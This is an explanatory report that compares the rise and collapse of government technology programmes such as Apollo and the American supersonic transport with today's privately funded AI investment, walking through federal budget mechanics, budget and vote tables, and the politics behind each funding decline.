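# When state-driven technology surges collapse, and what sustains AI investment instead

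## What is a state-driven technology surge, and what counts as its collapse?

A state-driven technology surge is a rapid rise in spending on one technology that a government starts, and mostly pays for, to pursue a national goal. It collapses when spending on that technology falls a long way and stays down. The American programme to land people on the Moon is the standard example of both. A 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compares it with the wartime project that built the atomic bomb and the energy research that followed the Arab oil embargo of 1973. In all three, funding rose sharply and then dropped quickly.

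These episodes matter again because companies now spend on artificial intelligence (AI) at a scale that only governments used to manage. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) assumed that the private sector could not afford an AI effort the size of the Manhattan Project. The five largest cloud companies are now on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over 2025 and 2026, according to a Fortune (2026) article citing the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Most of that money comes from companies and their investors, so the AI boom is not a state-driven surge. Comparing the two still lets us ask what governments and private investors each need in order to keep spending.

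The comparison draws mostly on four American programmes. Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first human into space. The supersonic transport, or SST, was a government-backed airliner meant to fly faster than sound. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, before a prototype had flown. Magnetic fusion research, which aims to generate power by fusing light atomic nuclei inside a magnetic field, grew quickly during the energy worries of the 1970s and later lost about half its funding. President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to develop a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, and it shrank into more modest missile defence work after the Cold War.

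No agreed level of spending separates a surge from an ordinary big project. Levin and Maas note that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) at their peak. LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves, cost less than $33 million a year. Levin and Maas attribute the difference to strategic urgency, since nobody feared that a rival would detect gravitational waves first. Speed and national purpose are better markers than size, because federal energy research never passed 0.1% of GDP and still rose and fell like the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

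A surge is also distinct from the enthusiasm that may accompany it. *Exuberant Innovations* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) treats Apollo as a societal bubble, a collective over-enthusiasm in which people lose some of their usual aversion to risk and invest more than sober judgement would support. That description may fit Apollo, but it cannot fit the Manhattan Project, because hardly anyone outside the project knew it existed.

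### How a government pays for a technology

*Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the White House's budget for fiscal year 2027, describes the stages American federal money passes through before anyone spends it. First, the President sends Congress a request, normally by early February, about eight months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. Congress then usually passes an authorisation, a law that sets up or continues a programme and may cap its funding. For most technology programmes, an authorisation provides no money. According to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, it typically names a sum "authorized to be appropriated", which a later law, the appropriation, has to provide.

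An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to make commitments. The agency then signs contracts, hires staff or awards grants, and each binding promise counts as an obligation. Actual spending, called outlays, comes later, when the government pays the bill. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to promise money that Congress has not granted.

The budget for a surge can change a good deal between the first request and the final appropriation. NASA, the American space agency, first asked for $1,110 million for fiscal 1962. The funding table in Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*, a copy of a NASA chronology, shows that NASA raised the request to $1,418 million in March 1961, the Bureau of the Budget approved only $1,235 million, and Congress appropriated $1,672 million. Apollo's funding rose from $29.5 million in the original request to $160 million. The Soviet Union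 put the first human into space while this budget was being decided.

A sponsor of this kind can cut funding at least once a year by appropriating less. Congress can also cancel spending authority that an agency has not yet committed, which budget law calls a rescission. It rescinded $9.4 billion in 2025. Since 1977 Congress has enacted all its regular appropriations on time for only three fiscal years. It usually fills the gap with a stopgap law, typically at the previous year's level, which does little harm to a steady programme but holds back one that planned to double. Most technology programmes depend on annual appropriations because they are in the discretionary part of the budget, which made up about 27% of federal outlays in 2025. Social Security and Medicare largely do not, because standing laws govern them.

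### Why commitments turn down before spending does

The gap between permission to spend and payment has an awkward consequence, as an invented example shows. Suppose Congress gives a programme $100 million, $300 million, $500 million, $300 million and $100 million in successive years, then nothing. The agency signs contracts for the whole of each appropriation in the year it arrives. Contractors bill as they work, so the agency pays out 30% of each appropriation in the first year, 50% in the second and 20% in the third.

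| Year | New appropriation ($m) | Paid from this year's money | Paid from last year's | Paid from the year before that | Total spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 300 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 140 |
| 3 | 500 | 150 | 150 | 20 | 320 |
| 4 | 300 | 90 | 250 | 60 | 400 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 150 | 100 | 280 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Appropriations for the programme peak in year 3. In year 4 Congress cuts them by 40%, but spending rises by a quarter to its own peak because contractors are still billing for the large contracts from the year before. In year 6 Congress appropriates no new money, yet the programme still pays out $110 million. Anyone who judged the programme by spending would call year 4 its best year, although firms bidding for new contracts would already know that funding had fallen.

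NASA's funding followed much the same course. According to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, its budget authority peaked at $5,250 million in fiscal 1965, then fell to $5,175 million in 1966 and $4,966 million in 1967. Outlays, reported in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, rose until 1966, when they reached $5,933 million, and in 1967 were still above their 1965 level. Outlays in 1966 exceeded any single year's appropriation because NASA was also spending money granted in earlier years. From 1962 to 1965 Congress granted the agency $15.85 billion and it paid out $13.07 billion, so it entered 1966 with roughly $2.8 billion in unspent authority.

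The length of the lag depends on what the money buys. The Treasury pays salaries within weeks of the obligation, while payments on a large construction project can stretch over several years. Budget officials estimate this timing, called the outlay rate or spendout rate, from past experience, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority* (2022) explains. Under the President's proposals for 2027, 22% of new authority would be spent only in later years. That average includes pensions and interest, which the government pays almost at once, so the share for a programme that builds rockets or reactors would be much higher.

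### How a company pays for a technology

A company has three main sources of money: cash from its business, sales of new shares, and debt. Spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. Accountants spread this expense over the years the assets are expected to last, so profit can look healthy while the company's cash is falling. If a company pays $10 billion upfront for chips that it expects to use for five years, its accounts deduct only $2 billion a year from profit. Free cash flow includes the full spending because it is the cash from operations minus all capex. A company with $100 billion of operating cash and $120 billion of capex has a free cash flow of minus $20 billion, and it must cover the gap from savings, new shares or loans.

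The firms that matter most for AI are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), BIS researchers expected AI firms to move from operating cash towards debt as their spending grew, with a fast-rising share from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, BIS researchers use the term "shadow borrowing" for some of these obligations, which work much like loans but mostly stay off the company's balance sheet.

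A company's board can cut its capex plan at any meeting, lenders can refuse or charge more, and shareholders can sell on any trading day. These checks are more numerous than those in Congress, which votes annually, and they act faster. They are also easier to avoid for a company that earns enough cash to need no outside money, because it has only its own board to persuade. Companies also order chips and sign leases well before they pay for them, so new orders should turn before reported capex does.

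### Four questions for every case

These differences between a treasury and a company suggest what to ask of any large technology programme:

1. Who pays?
2. Who can stop the money, and how often?
3. What counts as success?
4. Would anyone besides the sponsor buy the result?

The Congressional Research Service also used goal and customer as criteria, along with funding and the threat perceived by the public and politicians. Threat is not listed separately here because it works through the power to stop the money, which legislators tend not to use when they feel threatened. The Manhattan Project is the extreme case. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project something close to a blank cheque. Its planners had first estimated a cost of about $148 million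 for 1942 to 1944, but by 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion.

"Land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back" is a goal that everyone can understand and check, which helps to win votes, but once it is met, the main argument for the money is gone. Energy research had no clear point of success because its sponsors wanted several kinds of fuel, commercial viability and a cleaner environment all at once, and those aims sometimes conflicted.

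Whether a technology has other buyers matters most once the sponsor loses interest. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes American and British researchers who argued in 2010 that the two projects served "a single, government 'customer'" and did not need firms and individuals to take up the technology. Such a programme has no other buyer when that customer leaves. The US government was also the dominant early buyer of integrated circuits, as Haddad (2026) recounts in *Funding the future*, but private demand later grew far beyond government demand.

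### Three kinds of collapse

Apollo is the clearest case of a surge that ended because it reached its goal, with no lunar programme of similar size to follow. Other surges end when the sponsor cancels the work before completion, as happened to the SST and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed large fuel projects too risky for industry. The corporation closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had declined to support it. In other cases, funding shrinks or moves to a narrower purpose without anyone declaring an end. Federal energy research shrank in this way through the 1980s, and fusion and the Strategic Defense Initiative also belong in this group, though for different reasons.

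A cancellation is easy to date because a vote or an announcement marks it, but a gradual decline is easy to miss or dispute because a programme can survive under a new name with half the budget and different aims. The test for collapse must therefore track spending on the technology, whatever happens to the organisation. The Manhattan Project closed in 1946, but a new Atomic Energy Commission took over its work, so nuclear technology did not collapse.

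A plateau in funding does not count as a collapse either, although it can do harm. In *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Walter Valdivia describes how the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then barely moved. The surge had drawn in many young researchers, who then competed for flat funding, and the success rate of grant applications fell from 30% to 12%.

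### Few cases, with known endings

The cases are few and mostly American, and people remember them partly because they ended. Studying programmes chosen for their endings can show how surges collapse but not how often, because it leaves out those that settled into steady funding. Levin and Maas concede that their sample of precedents is limited. Valdivia suggests that moonshots, his word for such leaps in funding, are "unique historical events rather than a class of phenomena", which would make any general rule suspect.

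His own work offers a partial answer. He and Benjamin Clark examined four decades of federal research budgets, both in total and by agency, in a study that the think tank Brookings presented in *The politics of federal R&D*. Their sample therefore did not depend on how any one programme had ended. They found that budget jumps usually fade and agencies gradually return to their long-run rate of growth. This is better evidence of a general tendency than four famous programmes can provide, but it covers only one country's public budgets and has no direct bearing on money that companies raise from customers, shareholders and lenders.

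## Why did Apollo's budget fall before the first Moon landing?

NASA's budget peaked at $5.25 billion, which Congress approved in August 1964. By the time Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, the annual budget had fallen by more than a quarter. Part of the fall was normal, because designing and building a spacecraft costs more than flying it. The rest was political, because the alarm that had started the programme faded and President Lyndon Johnson had a war and a large set of social programmes to pay for.

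### The decision of 1961

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the United States was losing a space race, but he took office in January 1961 undecided about the Moon and put off by the cost. When James Webb, his new head of NASA, asked for 30% more money, Kennedy backed larger rockets and postponed the rest, according to Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*. He changed his mind in mid-April because the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth and a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba by Cuban exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs.

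Kennedy and Johnson, then his vice president, asked the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun which contest the United States could win: a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing there, or a crewed landing and return. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, von Braun thought the Soviets could soon build a space station. He gave the Americans a "sporting chance" of getting a craft to or around the Moon first and an "excellent chance" of landing the first crew. A crewed landing was so difficult that the Soviets' lead gave them little advantage.

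On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. A budget amendment the next day raised NASA's request for fiscal 1962 by $549 million to $1,784 million, 61% above President Eisenhower's January proposal. Congress authorised the whole sum in July, appropriated slightly less, and made up the difference with a supplement the following year. In November 1962 Kennedy privately told Webb and other officials, "I'm not that interested in space," according to a tape described in The Space Review. He was paying for the race because the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system".

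### The money, year by year

Fiscal years then ran from 1 July to 30 June, so the landing came in the first weeks of fiscal 1970. The sums below are budget authority from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, and the shares come from *Budget of NASA*, an encyclopaedia table.

| Fiscal year | NASA's budget ($m) | Share of federal spending | During the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 964 | 0.76% | Gagarin orbits; Kennedy sets the goal |
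| 1962 | 1,825 | 1.18% | John Glenn orbits the Earth |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 2.29% | Last flight of Mercury, the first crewed programme |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 3.52% | Kennedy offers a joint Moon mission; Johnson succeeds him |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 4.31% | First crewed flight of Gemini, the rehearsal for Apollo |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 4.41% | NASA's payments peak |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 3.45% | Fire kills the Apollo 1 crew |
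| 1968 | 4,587 | 2.65% | Congress cuts the request by 10% |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 2.31% | Apollo 8 orbits the Moon |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 1.92% | Apollo 11 lands |

NASA's share of federal spending peaks a year after its budget because the share measures outlays. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a chapter of NASA history, puts the 1965 share at 5.3%. That looks too high, since the government spent about $118 billion that year and $5.25 billion is 5.3% of only $99 billion.

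The first drop came mainly from a cut in construction funding. NASA's historical data book (NASA, 2023) divides each appropriation into construction, administration, and research and development. Between fiscal 1965 and 1966, the total fell by $75 million. Construction money fell by $203 million because the launch pads and test centres were largely paid for, while research and development money rose by $167 million and did not fall until the following year.

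Spending on the spacecraft and rockets then followed the usual course of a development project. Costs peak before the machine does its job, then decline as engineers move from solving problems to building and flying copies. *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, by the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, shows both following this curve. It puts the programme's total at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and the peak in 1966. A peak three years before the landing did not mean Apollo itself was in trouble. NASA's total budget fell, though, because no new project grew as Apollo shrank. The number of people working for NASA's contractors fell from 376,700 in mid-1965 to 211,200 in mid-1968, a year before the landing.

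### Who turned the money down

The White House began to reduce its support for NASA before Congress did. Johnson's requests for the agency fell from $5,445 million for fiscal 1965 to $5,260 million for 1966 and $5,012 million for 1967, and Congress cut the last two by only 1.6% and 0.9%. For fiscal 1968 he requested slightly more, $5.1 billion, but Congress cut $511 million.

President Johnson did not fight for Apollo's budget. When he signed NASA's authorisation in August 1967, he warned that the federal deficit, forecast at $8.1 billion early in the year, might reach $29 billion, and that the country had to separate "the necessary and the desirable". In *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, Compton (1989) attributes the squeeze to the growing war in Vietnam and to the Great Society, Johnson's domestic programmes on poverty, health and education.

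The fading sense of crisis is harder to date, but it had begun well before the Vietnam War took money from Apollo. By 1963 taxpayers were complaining about the cost and scientists about the neglect of other research. On 18 September Kennedy told Webb that without a military use the programme "does look like a stunt", according to the JFK Library (2011), which released the tape. In the same meeting Webb spoke of a "driving desire to cut the budget", Arab News' *New tape* (2011) reports.

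Two days later Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He had suggested this to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and Khrushchev had asked for disarmament first. The Soviet government was again noncommittal. Whatever Kennedy expected from the offer, making it showed that he no longer needed to win the race at any price. Congress cut NASA's request for fiscal 1964 by 10.7%, the deepest percentage cut of the Apollo years, though the budget still rose by 39%. After Kennedy was assassinated that November, Johnson and Webb defended Apollo as his wish, which made it awkward to attack.

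### How Webb protected the landing

Webb had expected support for Apollo to fade, so he tried to commit the president and Congress to the program for the long term. He largely failed, because no Congress can oblige the next one to fund a program. Johnson later said, "There was no commitment on succeeding Congresses to supply funds."

Webb stretched NASA's budget projections as far as he could so that the agency could still reach the Moon if it received less than it asked for. NASA had first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion, and in 1963 he projected that the whole agency would need more than $35 billion through 1970. He also built political support for the programme. Between 80% and 90% of NASA's budget went to outside contractors, and in 1965 Webb reminded Johnson that 20,000 companies had received some of it. He lobbied for Johnson's civil rights bill as a personal favour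 and later relied on the president's gratitude.

Webb's padding and politicking kept the landing on schedule but could not save the projects meant to follow it. In the fiscal 1968 budget, Apollo lost 2% of its request, while Apollo Applications, the plan to put the same rockets and spacecraft to further use, lost 31%. Space science lost 22%, including all the money for Voyager, a planetary programme unrelated to the later probes of that name. Congress also eliminated the money for studying advanced missions.

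### What the public thought

Apollo was less popular than many people remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003), a study by a Smithsonian historian, found that throughout the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think Apollo was worth the cost, except in July 1969, when 53% did. Between 45% and 60% said the government was spending too much on space. Gallup gives a similar summary of its own polls from the decade.

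Support was higher in 1964 polls cited by Gisler and Sornette, in which 64% to 69% of the public favoured landing an American on the Moon and 78% wanted to maintain or speed up the pace. Both sets of answers can be right, because people may like an idea but dislike its cost, and Launius cautions that answers about funding depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Opinion polls don't explain the budget very well. NASA's budget rose more than fivefold while the public was at best lukewarm. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut space spending and 16% wanted to raise it. Over the next three and a half years those shares changed only to 40% and 14%, while the budget fell by about a quarter. Launius concludes that the government went to the Moon for "hard-edged political reasons" arising from the Cold War. The public's lack of enthusiasm probably mattered more once the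 budget was falling. Polls regularly placed space near the top of the list of programmes to cut, so a member of Congress looking for savings in 1967 risked little by starting there.

### Was Apollo a social bubble?

Gisler and Sornette explain the rise and fall differently. In their view, societies drift towards caution, and only a bubble of shared over-enthusiasm, like the one they see in Apollo, moves people to take very large risks. They think such bubbles are useful on balance because a few of the resulting ventures lead to great discoveries. In Apollo's case, a small group of advocates started the process, and each endorsement made the next one easier until the enthusiasm grew on its own.

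If this is right, enthusiasm should have been broad while the money was growing, and backers should have played down the costs and risks. Support should then have fallen quickly, leaving innovations that had cost more than they were obviously worth. The end of Apollo fits this pattern. The press was already losing interest by the second landing, in November 1969, and Gisler and Sornette judge that many of Apollo's technical advances cost far more than they have so far returned. But a government that had paid for one spectacular demonstration and received it would also have stopped paying, so we cannot tell from the sudden stop which explanation is correct.

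The evidence on the breadth of support is weaker. Gisler and Sornette describe opinion in 1965 as "66% positive", but they count everyone who did not ask for a cut as a supporter. They also write that the complaints of 1963 had no direct effect in Congress, and they place the budget's peak in 1966. Their budget figures come from a NASA chronology that Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, warns readers not to use. The chronology's later totals for NASA include research and development but omit construction and administration. The full accounts show that the budget peaked in 1965 and that Congress made its deepest percentage cut in 1963, the year of the complaints.

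The people in charge didn't make light of the cost either. Webb inflated his estimates and Kennedy fretted about the price, which is close to the opposite of how people behave in a bubble. Personal risk-taking looks like better evidence of a bubble, but explorers may accept such risks whether or not the country is excited. John Stapp, an early researcher into the effects of acceleration, broke limbs and permanently damaged his eyes riding rocket sleds, and the astronaut Virgil Grissom called the conquest of space "worth the risk of life" two years before he died in the Apollo 1 fire. Yet Gisler and Sornette also quote astronauts from the Space Shuttle era, and they concede that those astronauts talk about risk in much the same way.

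Over-enthusiasm did exist, but among a narrower group. Many engineers and space advocates expected permanent stations on the Moon and Mars by the end of the century, and they were badly wrong. The public did not share their ambition. In 1969 Gallup found 39% in favour of an attempt to reach Mars and 53% against. Apollo also differed from a bubble in that its sponsors got the landing by the date they had set, while buyers in a bubble are usually mistaken about what they will get.

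### Did Apollo collapse, or was it finished?

In its budget proposal in 1973, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no further funding for it. Six crews had landed, five more than Kennedy's goal required. In *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*, the historian of technology Haigh (2019) argues that Apollo's aim was to do something "absurdly expensive and difficult once", with no direct economic return, and that nobody should expect such a project to turn into an industry.

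This argument has some merit, but it leaves out the missions NASA planned but did not fly. Thomas Paine, who succeeded Webb, cancelled Apollo 18, 19 and 20 to save money. Haigh himself describes the ending as an early cancellation and compares Apollo to a television show that lost its audience. After inflation, NASA's budget fell by 46% between fiscal 1965 and 1970. The New Atlantis essay attributes what followed to the hurry: NASA gave up on reusable space planes because they would have taken too long, and chose huge single-use rockets, which got astronauts to the Moon in time but made it very expensive to keep sending them.

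Crewed flight to the Moon collapsed even though NASA met its goal. After Apollo 17 in December 1972, nobody went back for more than fifty years. The agency survived on a smaller budget and moved on to the Space Shuttle, which never flew beyond Earth orbit. Some of the programme's effects, such as those of its early microchip orders, outlasted it.

### Artemis and the slow way back

Later presidents wanted to return to the Moon without paying Apollo's price. George W. Bush set a goal of 2020, but within about five years a review found the effort too underfunded and too far behind schedule to rescue. The current programme, Artemis, has had steadier support but no surge. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts its average cost since 2017 at about $6 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, against a peak of roughly $42 billion a year for Apollo. Artemis will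 have cost about $105 billion by its planned first landing in 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo by its first landing.

Apollo's and Artemis's funding differed in timing as much as in amount. Apollo received its largest sums early, when engineers had the most problems to solve, while Artemis received about the same each year whatever problems it faced. Some of Artemis's money may have been wasted. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports on contracts for equipment that NASA has since dropped.

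A crew flew around the Moon in 2026, at almost the same time as the White House proposed deep cuts to NASA, mostly to its science (Brown, 2026, *In 2026 NASA flew astronauts around the Moon for the first time*). An Ipsos poll taken just after the launch found that Americans thought the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs by 62% to 34% (Edwards-Levy, *Would you go to the moon?*). Pollsters in the 1960s asked a slightly different question, but this is more support than Apollo had even in the month of the landing. The current programme has a fraction of Apollo's money, so popularity alone evidently does not bring in Apollo-sized budgets.

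Competition with China might bring NASA more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would give the agency $24.9 billion, and the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, speaks of winning "the race against China to the Moon". *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) explains that the White House wants Americans to land in 2028, before Chinese astronauts arrive and before President Trump leaves office. Artemis received $7.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is $8.5 billion. On 23 November 2026 the White House asked for another $2 billion in the next stopgap law, because Congress had not completed any of its twelve regular spending bills and the existing stopgap runs out on 11 December. Without the extra money, Artemis would stay at its 2026 level.

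## Why was the American supersonic airliner cancelled while Concorde flew?

Congress stopped funding the American supersonic transport (SST) in March 1971, while Britain and France kept funding Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. Boeing's SST was larger and faster than Concorde and harder to engineer. It also faced a vote in Congress every year, while a treaty with no exit clause committed Britain to building Concorde with France. Unlike Apollo, whose only customer was the government, the SST had to win over airlines and their passengers.

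### Why a commercial airliner needed public money

The Boeing 707, which helped make American manufacturers dominant, owed a good deal to the Air Force, which bought a tanker version. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, a history thesis (Bell, 1974), describes how Boeing proved many refinements on the tanker before they reached the airliner. Advocates of the American supersonic transport (SST) expected similar help from the B-70, a bomber designed to cruise at Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound). But the Eisenhower administration cut the B-70 back to prototypes in 1959, as missiles took over its job, so somebody else had to pay for the SST's basic development.

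Most American airlines had only begun to profit from their first subsonic jets in 1962 and did not want to replace them with supersonic ones. Pan American and TWA were more interested because they would have to compete with foreign supersonic planes on long overseas routes. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was working on a similar aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-144. On 4 June 1963 Pan American ordered six Concordes. The next day, President Kennedy announced a program to build an American supersonic airliner.

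Kennedy wanted the government to pay 75% of the supersonic airliner's development cost, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers to pay the rest. The manufacturers objected, and Johnson's administration raised the public share to 90%. Boeing had resisted paying even a quarter of the supersonic plane's cost, but it later developed the 747 jumbo jet with its own money, which suggests it thought the 747 was the better investment.

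Supporters said the public would get its money back through a royalty on each plane sold. William Magruder, who ran the programme for the government, called the $1.3 billion "not a subsidy, it's a loan", according to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*. He expected the 300th sale to repay it and the 500th to bring the Treasury a profit of $1 billion. By then 26 airlines had reserved 122 aircraft, well under half the number needed to break even. The first reservations were a cheap way to hold a place in the queue, at $100,000 each for a plane that one transport economist thought might cost $60 million. Representative Jack Brooks also warned the House that the government would recover its money only if the plane met certain specifications, such as a titanium structure and a cruising speed of at least Mach 2.2 (Congressional Record, 1971).

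### Wings, weight and noise

Concorde's designers chose a speed just above Mach 2 because an aluminium airframe can withstand the heat at that speed, and the Soviet designers did much the same. In 1964 Johnson decided that the United States could not beat Concorde to market and should build a clearly better aircraft, a titanium airliner that would fly at close to Mach 3 and carry 298 passengers, compared with Concorde's 128.

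Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings pivoted in flight, spreading wide for lift at take-off and landing and sweeping back to reduce drag at supersonic speed. The Air Force's F-111 had flown with such wings, but it was much smaller. On Boeing's airliner, each pivot had to carry an enormous load without failing, so it needed a heavy bearing and a stronger structure around it. As the weight rose, the plane could carry fewer passengers and less fuel. Boeing asked for a delay in February 1968, gave up the swing wing later that year, and in January 1969 proposed a fixed wing much like the one in Lockheed's losing bid. The Tu-144 had made its first flight a few weeks earlier, and Concorde followed in March.

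The new design still had almost no margin for added weight. Its payload was about 50,000 pounds, or roughly 7% of its total weight of 750,000 pounds. At the side of the runway, its engines reached 124 decibels on a scale adjusted for annoyance, compared with 108 for subsonic jets. Leo Beranek, a sound specialist who supported the plane and chaired the government's advisory committee on community noise, said that a meaningful noise reduction would push the weight to nearly 800,000 pounds. That increase was about equal to the entire payload, so a quieter SST would have had to give up range, passengers or both.

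A gap of 16 decibels means about 40 times the sound energy, but people hear it as roughly three times as loud. The physicist Richard Garwin compared one SST taking off to fifty subsonic jets taking off together. Karl Kryter, who had devised the scale, thought this comparison was exaggerated but said the real increase was still beyond acceptable limits.

The sonic boom was a separate problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound pushes air aside so abruptly that it creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a bang along the whole supersonic part of the route. To find out how much of this the public would accept, the government flew fighters over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed 1,254 times in 1964, every hour during daylight for about five months. Residents made 15,452 complaints and filed 4,901 claims for damage. In surveys, 27% said they could not accept repeated booms, but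 a 750,000-pound airliner would have made stronger booms than the fighters did, and regular service would have continued indefinitely.

In April 1970 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it intended to forbid civil supersonic flight over the United States, and it did so in 1973. The plane could then have flown at full speed only on ocean routes. Noise also gave people who would never buy a ticket a reason to oppose the project, much as voters now oppose data centres proposed near them.

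### How Congress stopped paying

Congress had funded the SST every year since 1961, usually by wide margins. In 1970 the Nixon administration asked for $290 million to build two prototypes, while the Vietnam War was straining the budget and environmental campaigning was near its peak. Support then fell quickly, as the main votes show.

| Date | Chamber | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | 58 | 22 |
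| 27 May 1970 | House | 102 | 86 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 8 December 1970 | House | 213 | 174 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 217 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

The Senate rejected funding for the SST in December 1970, but House and Senate negotiators then agreed on $210 million. Opponents in the Senate held up the whole transport budget until they got a stopgap that paid for the SST only to 30 March 1971, with a separate vote before then.

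In that vote, House members could no longer keep their positions on the SST off the record. The House had long decided many amendments by "teller" votes, which counted members without recording their names, and in 1970 supporters of the SST had twice used a procedural motion to avoid a direct roll call. A reform passed that year allowed names to be recorded in teller votes. Sidney Yates, an Illinois Democrat who had tried to stop the plane since 1968, demanded a recorded vote on his amendment to delete the money. The House also had 56 new members. We can't tell how many votes each change shifted.

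Accounts of the result differ because the House voted twice that day. It first passed the Yates amendment by 217 to 204, according to *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14* in the congressional vote database Voteview. The House took that vote as a Committee of the Whole, the form in which it debates amendments, and then had to confirm it in formal session. It did so by 215 to 204, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15*. The news agency report NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* gives the same second tally but 218 to 204 for the first, and Bell gives 217 to 203. Both of these first-vote figures look like slips. Bell's count by party, 84 Republicans and 131 Democrats against the plane, adds up to 215, so it must come from the second vote.

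### The search for private money

The Senate agreed with the House six days later, and supporters had until the end of the month to find other money. Magruder said a committee of California and New York banks was about to give him an answer, but he thought the chances "extremely remote", NZPA-Reuter reported. The American Broadcasting Company said Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for the whole project, which officials in Tokyo denied. Asked about other ways of financing the prototypes, White House spokesman Ron Ziegler denied having said that the administration was examining any.

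No lender or buyer rescued the plane. This alone proves little, because six days is a short time to arrange such a large deal. But the programme had been looking for an alternative for longer than that. Magruder said several surveys of the options, apparently including government-guaranteed loans, had found direct funding from Congress to be the cheapest.

On 12 May the House voted to revive the SST with $85 million it had set aside for shutting the programme down. The Senate rejected the plan a week later by 58 to 37, then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The government had already spent $864 million, and closing the programme was expected to bring the total to about $1.1 billion. Boeing alone laid off thousands of workers.

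### Who defeated the plane

The opposition combined people who rarely worked together. William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth joined the campaign. Scientists warned that exhaust in the upper atmosphere might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer, though others disputed the size of the risk and nobody could settle it without a fleet in the air. William Proxmire, the Wisconsin senator who led the opposition in the Senate, argued that if the plane was such a good investment, Boeing should borrow the money from a bank. Liberals wanted the money spent on buses and trains, while fiscal conservatives did not want the government in the airliner business at all. *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, observed that economists and ecologists were for once on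 the same side. The aerospace industry, the main trade union federation and President Nixon supported the plane.

To find out which argument had counted most, Bell sent questionnaires in 1974 to 395 current and former members of Congress, including everyone he could identify as having changed sides. He received 134 replies, 114 of them usable. Those who had turned against the plane cited its cost, or better uses for the money, more often than the environment, and many still liked the idea of supersonic travel. Yet even the plane's supporters tended to credit environmentalists with its defeat. Bell concluded that neither environmentalists nor critics of the plane's cost could have won alone.

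He is probably right, but the survey is weak evidence. Only 19 of the 51 members who had moved from support to opposition gave usable answers, and they were recalling a vote from three years earlier. The vote tallies are simpler evidence for the same point. Three senators could have reversed the Senate's decision in March by changing their minds, and seven representatives could have reversed the House's first vote, so almost any source of opposition was necessary to the result.

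### Why Britain and France went on

The 1962 agreement to build Concorde had the status of an international treaty, so if Britain pulled out, France could sue it in the International Court of Justice for a very large sum. The cost of Concorde rose to about five times the first estimate of £150 million to £170 million, and British ministers began to regret the project. But the French government wanted the plane for national prestige and to develop French industry, whatever its commercial prospects. Mary Goldring, an editor at The Economist, told a congressional committee in 1970 that Britain would have left years earlier if it had considered only the cost. She said it had stayed because of the treaty and to avoid losing face and 60,000 jobs.

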